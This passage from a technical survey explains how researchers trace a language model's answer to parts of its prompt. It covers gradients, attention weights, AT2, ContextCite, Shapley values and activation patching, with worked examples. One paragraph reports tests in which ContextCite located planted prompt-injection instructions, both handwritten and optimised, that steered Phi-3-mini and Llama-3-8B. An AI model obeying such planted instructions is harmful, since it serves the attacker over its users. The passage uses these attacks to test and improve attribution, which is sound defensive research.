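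A token's embedding (the vector that represents it on entering the model) has thousands of entries, and so does its gradient. In their 2024 comparison, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a common summary that adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum measures how sensitive the answer is to moving the embedding in any direction, rather than the effect of moving it towards a particular alternative. It also discards the sign, so a document that makes the answer less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely.

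Naming the alternative fixes the direction. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the formula for a method called input-times-gradient when the alternative is a second prompt. Applied to the embeddings of a document d and its replacement d′, it reads

score = (embedding in d − embedding in d′) · gradient at d

This score predicts the effect of the replacement by extending a straight line from the original prompt. The prediction still fails under saturation, as in the two-document example, where the score is 1 × 0.0007.

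### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients use the slope along the whole way from the alternative to the original. The alternative is called the baseline. The method takes a series of points on the straight line between the two, computes the gradient at each, and multiplies the average by the difference:

score of a = (a − a′) · average of ∂p/∂a along the line from baseline to input

In the example, the baseline is the case where both documents are absent. The line from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1 crosses the steep part of the curve, and each document gets an exact score of 0.476. Using only five points on the line gives 0.44 instead. The exact scores add up to 0.95, the difference between having both documents and having neither. Scores from the exact method always add up to this difference, a property known as completeness.

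With a different baseline, where b stays at 1 and only a moves from 0 to 1, the first document gets 0.047 and the second gets 0. Both this calculation and the earlier one are correct, but they measure different things. The earlier one splits the documents' joint effect equally between them, while this one gives the effect of one document when the other is present. Reading 0.476 as the loss from deleting one document therefore overstates that loss by a factor of about ten. Choosing a baseline means choosing an alternative, as the do-operator also requires, but the choice is easier to overlook when software makes it by default.

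The line between the two prompts also passes through points that don't correspond to real text. The point halfway between the embeddings of "Kampala" and "Jinja" is not the embedding of any word, so the model's response to it may have little to do with its response to real documents. The line also exists only if the two prompts can be aligned token by token.

Arora and colleagues discuss a more general result, a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The theorem shows that complete, linear methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near a given input. It doesn't show that they usually fail, but it does mean that completeness doesn't guarantee accuracy.

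### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about attention in 2019, before most of them were working with today's kind of language model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and have a single attention layer on top. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. These are some of their averages:

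| Task | Attention and deletion, recurrent network | Attention and gradient, recurrent network | Attention and gradient, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (negative reviews) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

In the simple network, each position holds information only about its own word. Agreement was much closer there, which suggests that mixing information across positions causes much of the disagreement, as Jain and Wallace also argue. Gradients agreed with deletion better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average.

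*Attention is not Explanation* also kept the trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that would leave its output almost unchanged. The search often succeeded. In one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" did not change the prediction. The paper argued that the two words cannot both be the reason, so showing a reader the original weights is misleading.

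Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but not the second. The network learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, so it would not have produced the weights that someone inserts afterwards. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained alternative weights and tested them in a simpler network that processed each word separately. In predicting diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with uniform ones, so the original weights did carry information about which words mattered. On another medical task, however, the alternatives did just as well.

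The one-head example supports their objection. Weights of 0 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.88 for everything else also add 0.36 to the logit. B is the document that matters under both sets of weights. Replacing the attention weights is an intervention on the weights, so it shows whether the output depends on those exact weights, but not what would happen without the document. For attribution, the weak agreement between attention and deletion is the more relevant finding, and neither side disputes it.

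*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to score input tokens by importance should use saliency methods such as gradients, which were designed for that purpose. The correlations above give this some support. But saturation is a reason for caution, and a stronger one when more passages repeat the same fact.

### Increasing attention and measuring the result

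The work above used older networks, mostly for classification. Dangal and Shakya ran a more direct test on four transformers that generate text, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. In all heads and layers, they added a constant to the match scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which are hypothesized to help the model carry context across a sentence. At the strongest setting, this increased the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%. If attention measured influence, the increase should have improved predictions.

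GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant change. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though with only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. By contrast, inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words. They conclude that these tokens help through what the model computes at their positions rather than through how much attention those positions receive.

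This fits the formula for a single head, in which extra weight on a token changes the total only if the token's push differs from the current average. It is weaker evidence about documents, because the intervention raised attention to grammatical words everywhere at once, and we can't infer much from that about a particular head that attends to a particular passage. In addition, the increase was confirmed only for tokens five positions back, but many of the null results are for longer distances.

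A second experiment in the same paper supports its conclusion less than Dangal and Shakya suggest. They placed four invented facts in a text and checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B did so in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention declines less with distance in OPT-1.3B, so its higher success rate is what one would expect if attention did matter, although Dangal and Shakya regard the result as contrary to what that decline would predict. Better evidence for their conclusion is that both models improved as the fact moved further away and received less attention, though the spacing between the facts also changed.

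### Calibrating attention against deletion

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well attention identifies the sources of an answer. They averaged the weights over all heads and layers, deleted the sources with the highest scores, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They ran the same test on their own method, ContextCite, which bases its scores on random deletions. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini on the same three benchmarks. Users therefore can't tell whether attention will work well for their model without running deletions, which using attention was supposed to make unnecessary.

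Attention can look better under other tests. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces statements in conversations with AI agents back to earlier turns. On one dataset with Qwen2.5-7B, an attention-based method scored 56.0 for recall of the labelled sources, against 41.6 for ContextCite. Searching for text with a similar meaning scored higher than either, at 59.3, without examining the model's computation. The labels mark where in the conversation the information came from. They do not record whether removing that turn would have changed the output, so a high score here is closer to evidence of corroborative attribution.

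The most constructive response to the failure on Phi-3-mini is AT2 (short for "Attribution with Attention"), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2025. It keeps the attention weights but stops treating all heads alike. For each head, it adds up the attention on a source's tokens and averages this over the tokens of the answer. The source's score is then

score of source = Σ θ(head) · attention of that head to the source, summed over all heads

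Each θ is a fixed coefficient that sets how much that head counts. If all the coefficients are equal, the formula reduces to averaged attention. Suppose one head gives document A 0.60 and document B 0.10, and another gives A 0.05 and B 0.50 (invented figures). Equal coefficients put A slightly ahead, 0.325 to 0.30. If the second head is the one that retrieves answers, coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 put B well ahead, 0.46 to 0.105.

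The coefficients come from interventions. For each of 2,000 training examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times, each time blocking attention to about half of the sources, chosen at random, and recording the log-odds of the original answer. The sum of the visible sources' scores serves as the prediction for each run, and training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these predictions and the recorded log-odds. Training happens once for each language model. After that, scoring a new answer requires only the attention weights from the ordinary run.

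AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of questions and news summaries, and on a reasoning model whose answers were traced to its chain of thought. It consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients. It was about as accurate as ContextCite's method of fitting separate scores to each answer, even when that method used many deletions per answer. This was also true for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention was again poor. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on the task in question, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

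The learned coefficients may also explain why averaging works better for some models than others. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, so averaging over all layers mostly adds noise. They are spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports this pattern but does not test the explanation, so it is only a guess.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring an answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software must recompute the attention weights, whereas the deletion method needs at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. AT2 therefore requires less total computation than deletion after about 2,000 answers, which is not many for a deployed system but is a lot for someone investigating a few suspicious citations. On questions that require combining two passages, keeping only the passages with the highest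 AT2 scores in the prompt improved the answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by 32 deletions.

Attention weights can therefore predict causal effects quite well, once someone has measured such effects and used them to decide which heads to trust. By the definition used here, AT2 is still correlational when it scores a new answer, because it changes nothing in that run. Its causal information comes from the training runs and is specific to the model and the way of hiding a source used in them. Because its scores are additive, AT2 has the same trouble with duplicate passages as the equation that Wei and colleagues fit.

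AT2 is also limited because its training measures success by correlation, which ignores scale. If hiding the documents lowers the log-odds of one answer by 0.2 and of another by 20, the same scores can fit both equally well, as long as the documents' effects are in the same proportions. AT2 can therefore rank the Kampala document above an irrelevant one without indicating whether the model would have answered "Kampala" anyway. Finding that out requires removing the document and scoring the answer again.

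## What does removing a document measure?

When a prompt contains several documents, the effect of removing one depends on which others remain. Methods that remove text differ mainly in which combinations they remove and in how they turn the results into a score for each source.

### Leaving out one source at a time

Let v(S) be the log-probability of the original answer when the prompt contains only the sources in the set S. The leave-one-out score is

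score of source i = v(all sources) − v(all sources except i)

Removing a document measures the effect defined earlier, with deletion as the alternative. It takes one run per source and one for the full prompt, so five retrieved documents need six runs. Using sentences as the sources takes far more. In TyDi QA, a benchmark whose contexts are whole Wikipedia articles, the examples that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used have 166 sentences on average and 872 at most.

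In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the scores from fewer runs. They give each token a masking level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked), and use derivatives at 0 to predict the output at 1. A plain gradient uses only the slope at 0, so it fails under saturation. Their method adds the higher-order terms of the Taylor series, which describe how the slope changes. If these terms shrink fast enough, the number of runs depends on the permitted error ε, not on the length of the prompt. The number grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε, and they prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For ε = 0.01 the expression is about 215, so the method is suited to prompts with thousands of tokens and would save no runs on five documents. In their tests on Llama-3.2-1B,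 the terms shrank roughly as the theory requires.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, removes about half of the sources at a time. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences, and fix the answer, or one statement within it.
2. Draw a random mask, a list of d ones and zeros in which each source has an even chance of being kept (1) or removed (0).
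3. Delete the removed sources and compute the probability p that the model now gives to the fixed answer.
4. Convert p to log-odds, y = log(p/(1 − p)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new masks, 32 times or more.
6. Fit the equation ŷ = b + Σ w(i) · mask(i), summed over all sources, to the recorded values of y.
7. Report each weight w(i) as the score of source i.

Step 4 uses log-odds because they can take any value, as a linear equation can, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Step 6 fits the weights using LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to Σ |w(i)|. The penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

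Assuming that only a few sources matter often makes it possible to determine the weights of more than 32 sources from 32 runs, which could not be done otherwise. This assumption usually holds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two, and they often found few relevant sentences even in long contexts. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k · log d, where k is the number of sources that matter and d is the total number of sources.

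The paper's main example is an answer by Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica, with a context of 98 sentences. Thirty-two masks were enough to fit the linear equation. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the recorded log-odds fell into four clusters according to which of the two were present. Removing both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of the drops from removing each alone, which is consistent with the linear equation.

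### Two tests of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge any set of attribution scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop measures what happens when the k highest-scoring sources are removed together:

top-k drop = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all but the top k)

A larger drop means the method found more important sources. For k = 1, no method can do better than leave-one-out, which measures the drop from removing each source on its own.

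The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the sources instead of only the top few. For each of a new set of random masks, it adds up the scores of the sources the mask keeps and uses the sum to predict the probability of the answer. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Multiplying every score by ten would change neither result, so both tests check whether a method orders the sources correctly, but not whether it gets the size of their effects right.

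The main comparison used up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks, two for question answering and one for news summarization, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on both tests, and more masks improved it further. A smaller comparison with Llama-3-70B gave similar results. The LDS was lower when the sources were single words, perhaps because the effect of one word depends more on the words around it.

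The LDS somewhat favours ContextCite, because it draws its masks in the same way as those used to fit ContextCite. Leave-one-out uses only prompts with a single source missing, so predicting the effect of removing half the context is a hard test for it.

Planted instructions provide a different kind of check, since the experimenter knows what caused the answer. ContextCite gave the planted text the top score in 18 of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, in 85% of 22 attacks that used computer-optimised strings, and in 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted string, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

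### When two documents state the same answer

Documents A and B are the two passages from the earlier invented example that state the same fact. The answer has probability 0.95 with either or both documents and 0.30 with neither. The outcome here is the plain probability, to keep the arithmetic simple. Leave-one-out gives both documents a score of zero, although together they raise the probability by 0.65.

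Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide this joint effect between the documents. Imagine adding the documents to an empty prompt one at a time. If A comes first, it raises the probability by 0.65 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, the gains are reversed. A document's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders, which is 0.325 for each. In general, for n documents,

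Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

where |S| is the number of documents in S. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in S come before i. The values always add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one, here 0.65.

Unlike with these duplicates, the model sometimes needs both documents. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What is the weather in the capital of Suvsambil?" One document names the capital of this fictional country, and another gives the weather there. Suppose the answer has probability 0.95 with both documents and 0.30 otherwise.

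| Measurement | What it tells us | Each of two duplicates | Each of two documents needed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the document from the full prompt | whether it is necessary | 0 | 0.65 |
| Add the document to an empty prompt | whether it is sufficient | 0.65 | 0 |
| Shapley value | its share of the joint effect | 0.325 | 0.325 |

All these numbers are correct. An engineer who wants to shorten the prompt needs to know whether a document is necessary, and can safely drop either duplicate, though not both. A reader who wants to check the answer against one document needs to know whether it is sufficient. The Shapley value would suit a publisher paid for its share in the answer, but it is the same in both columns, so it cannot distinguish a duplicate from one of two documents that are both needed. This is another reason to report necessity and sufficiency separately, as *CoverSynth*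 (2026) does for test questions used to evaluate retrievers. *CoverSynth* measures sufficiency as the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the annotated evidence alone, and necessity as the share of pieces of evidence whose removal then makes the answer wrong.

ContextCite also gives each of two duplicates 0.325 if we use probability as the outcome and ignore the LASSO penalty, because B is absent from half of the masks. With more copies, its scores fall below the Shapley values. If five documents state the answer, each has a Shapley value of 0.13. Under random masks, a copy matters only when the other four are absent, which happens one time in sixteen, so ContextCite would give each about 0.04. The five scores add up to about 0.20, although the documents jointly contribute 0.65.

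Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear equation to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and they suggest holding back a few masks to check its predictions. This check would reveal the failure in the example with two duplicates. The equation fitted to the log-odds predicts a probability of 0.53 when both documents are missing, but the actual probability is 0.30.

Another solution is to remove all copies of a fact together, as *One Fact, Many Places* did in the masking experiment described earlier. The paper found a copy outside the annotated location for 19.5% of the questions in one benchmark of long documents, and for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. Masking the copies found by an automatic search closed 78% of the gap in effect between masking only the annotated location and masking every known copy.

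This still doesn't show which copy the model used. It may have taken the answer from A alone or from B alone, and in either case it could have used the other document if the first had been missing. Each of the four prompts would give the same probability in both cases, as *One Fact, Many Places* points out. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from inside the model.

### Approximating Shapley values

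Exact Shapley values need a run for every subset of the documents, which is 32 runs for five documents and 1,024 for ten. The 98 sentences about Antarctica would need about 3 × 10²⁹. Approximations rely on sampling or simplifying assumptions. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that one step of its method treats the documents as independent, which is unrealistic when they were all retrieved for the same question.

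Nematov and colleagues tested several approximations on 200 questions, half of them biomedical, with ten documents each, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values for comparison. Kernel SHAP came closest. Like ContextCite, it fits a linear equation, but it gives more weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all of the documents, so that the result approaches the Shapley values. With 100 runs, the document scores from both Kernel SHAP and ContextCite had a correlation above 0.95 with the exact values.

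They also searched exhaustively for the k documents whose joint removal lowered the answer's log-probability most, and counted how many of these were in each method's top k. The table gives results for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions typed into Google. The last row shows what random guessing would score.

| Method | Runs per question | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
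| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out is far better than chance for k = 2 but only slightly better for k = 5. ContextCite does as well with 100 runs as the exact values from all 1,024, so there is little reason to compute the exact values for this purpose. Even the exact values miss about a fifth of the documents, because an average over all subsets is not designed to find the most damaging joint removal.

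A final experiment used invented facts so that the model could not answer from memory. When two documents stated the same fact, whichever came first in the prompt received the higher score. Nematov and colleagues call this a position bias, but their own example suggests that the bias may belong to the model rather than the attribution method. Asked how people greet each other in fictional Blimpton, Mistral-7B answered "touching elbows while saying" when the document with that wording came first, and "the elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase" when the other did. In each case the model took its wording from the first document, so a method that scores those exact words should give that document more credit.

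When a question needed two documents in sequence, every method gave more credit to the document containing the final answer than to the one linking it to the question. Nematov and colleagues consider this a failure because they think the model needs both to answer. But in their example, about the salary of a planet's most popular actor, the second document names an actor and gives her salary. A model that sees only this document could easily guess that she is the actor in question, in which case the linking document does matter less.

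### Comparing whole distributions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, return to removing one sentence at a time but change the outcome. Their method, ARC-JSD, compares the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary and not just for the tokens of the answer. At each position in the answer, let P be the distribution with the full context, Q the distribution without the sentence, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

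JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log[Q(w)/M(w)], summed over all tokens w

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most 1 if the logarithm has base 2. A sentence's score is the sum of these values over all positions in the answer. The score has no sign, so a sentence that made the answer less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

ARC-JSD was tested with four Qwen2 and Gemma2 models on three question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy was how often the top-ranked sentence was the one that annotators had marked. ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the baselines, which included ContextCite. This is indirect evidence about what caused the models' answers, because the annotators marked the sentences that support the correct answer, and nobody checked whether the models had used them.

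The compute comparison is also less favourable to ARC-JSD than it looks. Li and colleagues report speedups of up to three times, but acknowledge that ContextCite with 32 runs needs less compute once a context has more than 32 sentences. They count each of those runs as reading 32 sentences, whatever the length of the context, but each run actually reads about half of the context. On their longest benchmark, with 94 sentences per question, ARC-JSD therefore reads nearly six times as much text as ContextCite with 32 runs, and about 30% less than ContextCite with 256.

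If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no evidence from the context. This can be wrong when two sentences state the same fact, because both can score near zero even though the answer depends entirely on having one of them.

ARC-JSD also ranks parts of the model. It removes the top-ranked sentence, then compares each attention head's output with its output in the full run. It converts these outputs to probabilities over tokens with the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as if it were the model's final one. Heads in the higher layers changed most. Unlike activation patching, this method doesn't insert anything from one run into the other. It shows that a head's output changed when the sentence was removed, but the head may only be passing on a change from an earlier layer, or later layers may not use its output.

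Li and colleagues therefore switched off the ten highest-ranked heads, which shifted the answer distributions by 2.23 on average, against 1.53 for ten random heads. The random result had a spread of 0.76, so the difference is suggestive at best. Turning down a few top-ranked heads and MLP layers when they pushed the model away from the answer worked better. With Qwen2-7B, this reduced the share of answers that contradicted the truth despite a supporting sentence from 13.4% to 8.2%, while turning down random components reduced it only to 12.7%.

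### Removing, replacing and duplicating

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, compared three changes to a retrieved passage. They removed it, replaced it with one that does not support the answer, or added a second copy. For each question BM25 selected five passages, and the change was made to one that the model reported using, preferably one that annotators had also marked as evidence. The effects therefore describe passages that were likely to matter. These are the shares of correct answers:

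| Benchmark and model | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 0.585 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.585 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | 0.540 | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.510 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 | 0.690 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.670 |

In a separate run without any passages, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so removing one well-chosen passage caused most of the drop in accuracy that came from removing all five.

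Jain and Vedam also measured how much each change altered the run as a whole, including which passages the model listed as used. On HotpotQA with Qwen-3 8B, this "trace divergence" was 0.63 for removal and 0.07 for duplication, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the figure for removal is automatic, because the model can't list a passage that isn't there. Duplication altered the run even though accuracy stayed exactly the same.

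In a test on 51 HotpotQA questions with two supporting passages in the prompt, removing one passage lowered F1 by an average of 0.205 or 0.186, depending on the passage, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. Much of the difference between the joint loss and the single losses comes from averaging over questions that depend on different passages, rather than from interaction between the passages. Compared question by question with the larger of the two single losses, the joint loss was only 0.046 greater on average. Interaction was clearest in 13.7% of the questions, about seven of the 51, where removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both made the model fail. Leave-one-out would have given both passages a score of zero in those cases.

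### What else a deletion changes

Deleting a document also shortens the prompt, but the results of CUE-R suggest that length matters little with five passages. Replacing a passage, which keeps the number of passages the same, was about as harmful as removing it. Duplicating a passage lengthens the prompt, but lowered scores by at most three percentage points.

Coherence is a greater problem when the sources are sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. The deletion therefore adds a false claim as well as removing a true one, and the score combines both effects. Whole documents are less likely to depend on each other in this way, but a score for a document can't show which sentence mattered. *CoverSynth* rightly treats deleting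 a passage and deleting a quotation from it as different interventions.

Random masks create contexts that are less like normal use, because half the sentences are missing. A ContextCite score is an average over many such contexts, so it may differ from the effect of deleting one sentence from an otherwise intact prompt.

### Models that hide their probabilities

An outside user can remove a document and query a closed model again, but often cannot get the probability the model then gives the original answer. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), the services most people use to reach the leading models return at best the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens. The Claude and GPT-5 families return none.

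For a yes-or-no question, the user needs only the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", because their difference equals the log-odds of "yes" against "no". *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) extends attribution to longer answers on commercial services that return token log-probabilities.

If a service returns only text, experimenters can still compare the accuracy of many answers with and without a document, as Jain and Vedam did with GPT-5.2. This gives an average effect, but to measure the effect on a single answer they would have to sample many times under each condition. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid this repeated sampling by training a separate network on the closed model's past outputs to judge which sentences of a prompt and a response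 belong together. A second, smaller network learns from the first to score new answers without calling the closed model. This scoring is correlational in the sense used here because it changes nothing in the closed model's run.

Deletions on an open model can substitute for deletions on a closed one only if the two models respond in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether models do so, using eleven from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They took 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about a passage, deleted one sentence at a time from each, and recorded the change in log-odds. For each pair of models, they computed the squared correlation between the two sets of changes, which is 1 if one model's changes predict the other's perfectly.

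The median agreement over all pairs was 0.451 for deleting sentences and 0.168 for deleting single words. Noise does not explain the result for sentences, since shuffled data gave 0.175 and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913. The models agreed better on the answers themselves, with a median of 0.718 for the log-odds before any deletion. Much of this difference comes from agreeing on whether the answer is yes or no. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, the median was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for deletions.

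Comparing the models by attention would have given a misleading impression of agreement. Average attention to each sentence was very similar across open models (median 0.904), but it explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the effects of deletion.

An open model can still help find the most important sentence. On the third of prompts where a single segment supported the answer most strongly, Qwen2.5-14B identified the passage sentence with the greatest influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for word overlap and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 47% of the time.

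*Tokengeist* also uses open models to analyse conversations written by a closed one, GPT-4.1. It traces a statement to an earlier turn, then repeats the process from that turn until it reaches something the user or system supplied. With its two strongest attention-based methods, this repeated tracing raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average. The labels record only where the information came from, so the result shows that an open model can follow a fact through a transcript, but doesn't show what caused GPT-4.1 to write it.

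## How is activation patching set up to trace a document's influence?

Activation patching measures which components of the model a document's influence on an answer passes through, while removing the document measures only whether it had an influence. The experimenter runs the model on two slightly different prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and records how much the output changes. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, but on a variable inside the model instead of on the prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) write it as do(n ← n(x′)), which sets a component n to the value it takes on another prompt x′.

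### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a general recipe. Applied to the Kampala prompt, it goes as follows:

1. Write a clean prompt with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and a corrupted prompt that is identical except that the document names Jinja.
2. Check that the two prompts have the same number of tokens and that the model answers them differently.
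3. Run the model on the clean prompt and save (cache) its activations.
4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record its logits for Kampala and Jinja.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one site with the saved one, and let all later layers compute as usual.
6. Record the logits again, and repeat step 5 for every other site of interest.

All of this requires access to the model's activations, so it rules out models that are available only as a service.

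A site is a component at a token position, for example the residual stream after layer 10 at the last word of the document. Corresponding words must therefore occupy the same positions in both prompts. If "Kampala" had three tokens and "Jinja" two, every later word would come one position earlier in the corrupted prompt, and patching would copy activations to the wrong words. The easiest solution is to pick a replacement city with the same number of tokens. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024), which patched a retriever rather than a model that writes answers, made its documents equally long by adding a filler word such as "a".

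Positions before the first changed word need no patching. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so activations before the change are the same in both runs, and copying them has no effect. Van Dort and Heuss therefore limit their position-by-position patches to the part of the prompt where the two runs diverge. After the changed word, even identical words can have different activations, because attention may have carried information about the city's name to them.

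Patching can only locate components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt matters a lot. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version locates those that represent the language. For a retrieved document, changing "Kampala" to "Jinja" traces how the model carries the answer, and changing "Uganda" to "Kenya" traces how it determines that the document is relevant to the question. Replacing the whole document with an irrelevant one changes both the answer and the document's relevance, so the effect is larger but harder to interpret.

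Some experimenters add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of writing a second document, then restore clean activations one site at a time. This version is often called causal tracing. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with replacing the key words with similar ones. When they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the strongest effect was two to five times higher with noise. They recommend replacement because noise may produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

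### Scoring a patch

The usual outcome is the logit difference, here z(Kampala) − z(Jinja). Zhang and Nanda, like van Dort and Heuss, rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run (invented figures). The score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch recovered three-quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. The odds are 55 to 1 for Kampala over Jinja in the clean run, 7 to 1 for Jinja in the corrupted run, and 12 to 1 for Kampala after the patch.

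The same patch scores higher on the probability scale. If the two cities share all the probability, Kampala has 0.98 in the clean run, 0.12 in the corrupted run and 0.92 after the patch, which gives a score of 0.93. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because what each component adds to the residual stream translates roughly into an addition to the logit difference. The effect of the same addition on a probability depends heavily on its starting value.

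Logit differences can also mislead. A patch that damaged the model and left the two cities equally likely would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.33 without restoring any information about Kampala. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

The score is also unreliable when the choice of document barely affects the answer. If the logit difference is 4.0 with one document and 3.8 with the other, a patch that moves it by only 0.1 scores 0.5. It makes sense to swap the documents first and patch only if the answer changes substantially. Van Dort and Heuss keep only examples in which the two runs clearly favour opposite tokens.

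### Sweeping over the sites

A common first sweep patches the residual stream at each position and layer. These invented scores show what it might find in a model with 32 layers:

| Position patched | Before layer 1 | After layer 10 | After layer 20 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City in the document | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 |
| "Uganda" in the question | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Last position in the prompt | 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

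The first and last columns follow from the set-up. Before layer 1, the runs differ only at the city (assuming it is one token), so restoring that position restores everything. After layer 32, the model computes its answer from the last position alone. The columns in between are the informative ones, and they show that most of the information about the city moves from the document to the end of the prompt between layers 10 and 20.

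Chen and colleagues found such a pattern in TAS-B, a six-layer retriever that computes a document's ranking score from one special token at the start. They added an extra copy of a query word to a document and traced how this raised the score. The information stayed mainly at the occurrences of that word until the last two layers, where it moved to the special token.

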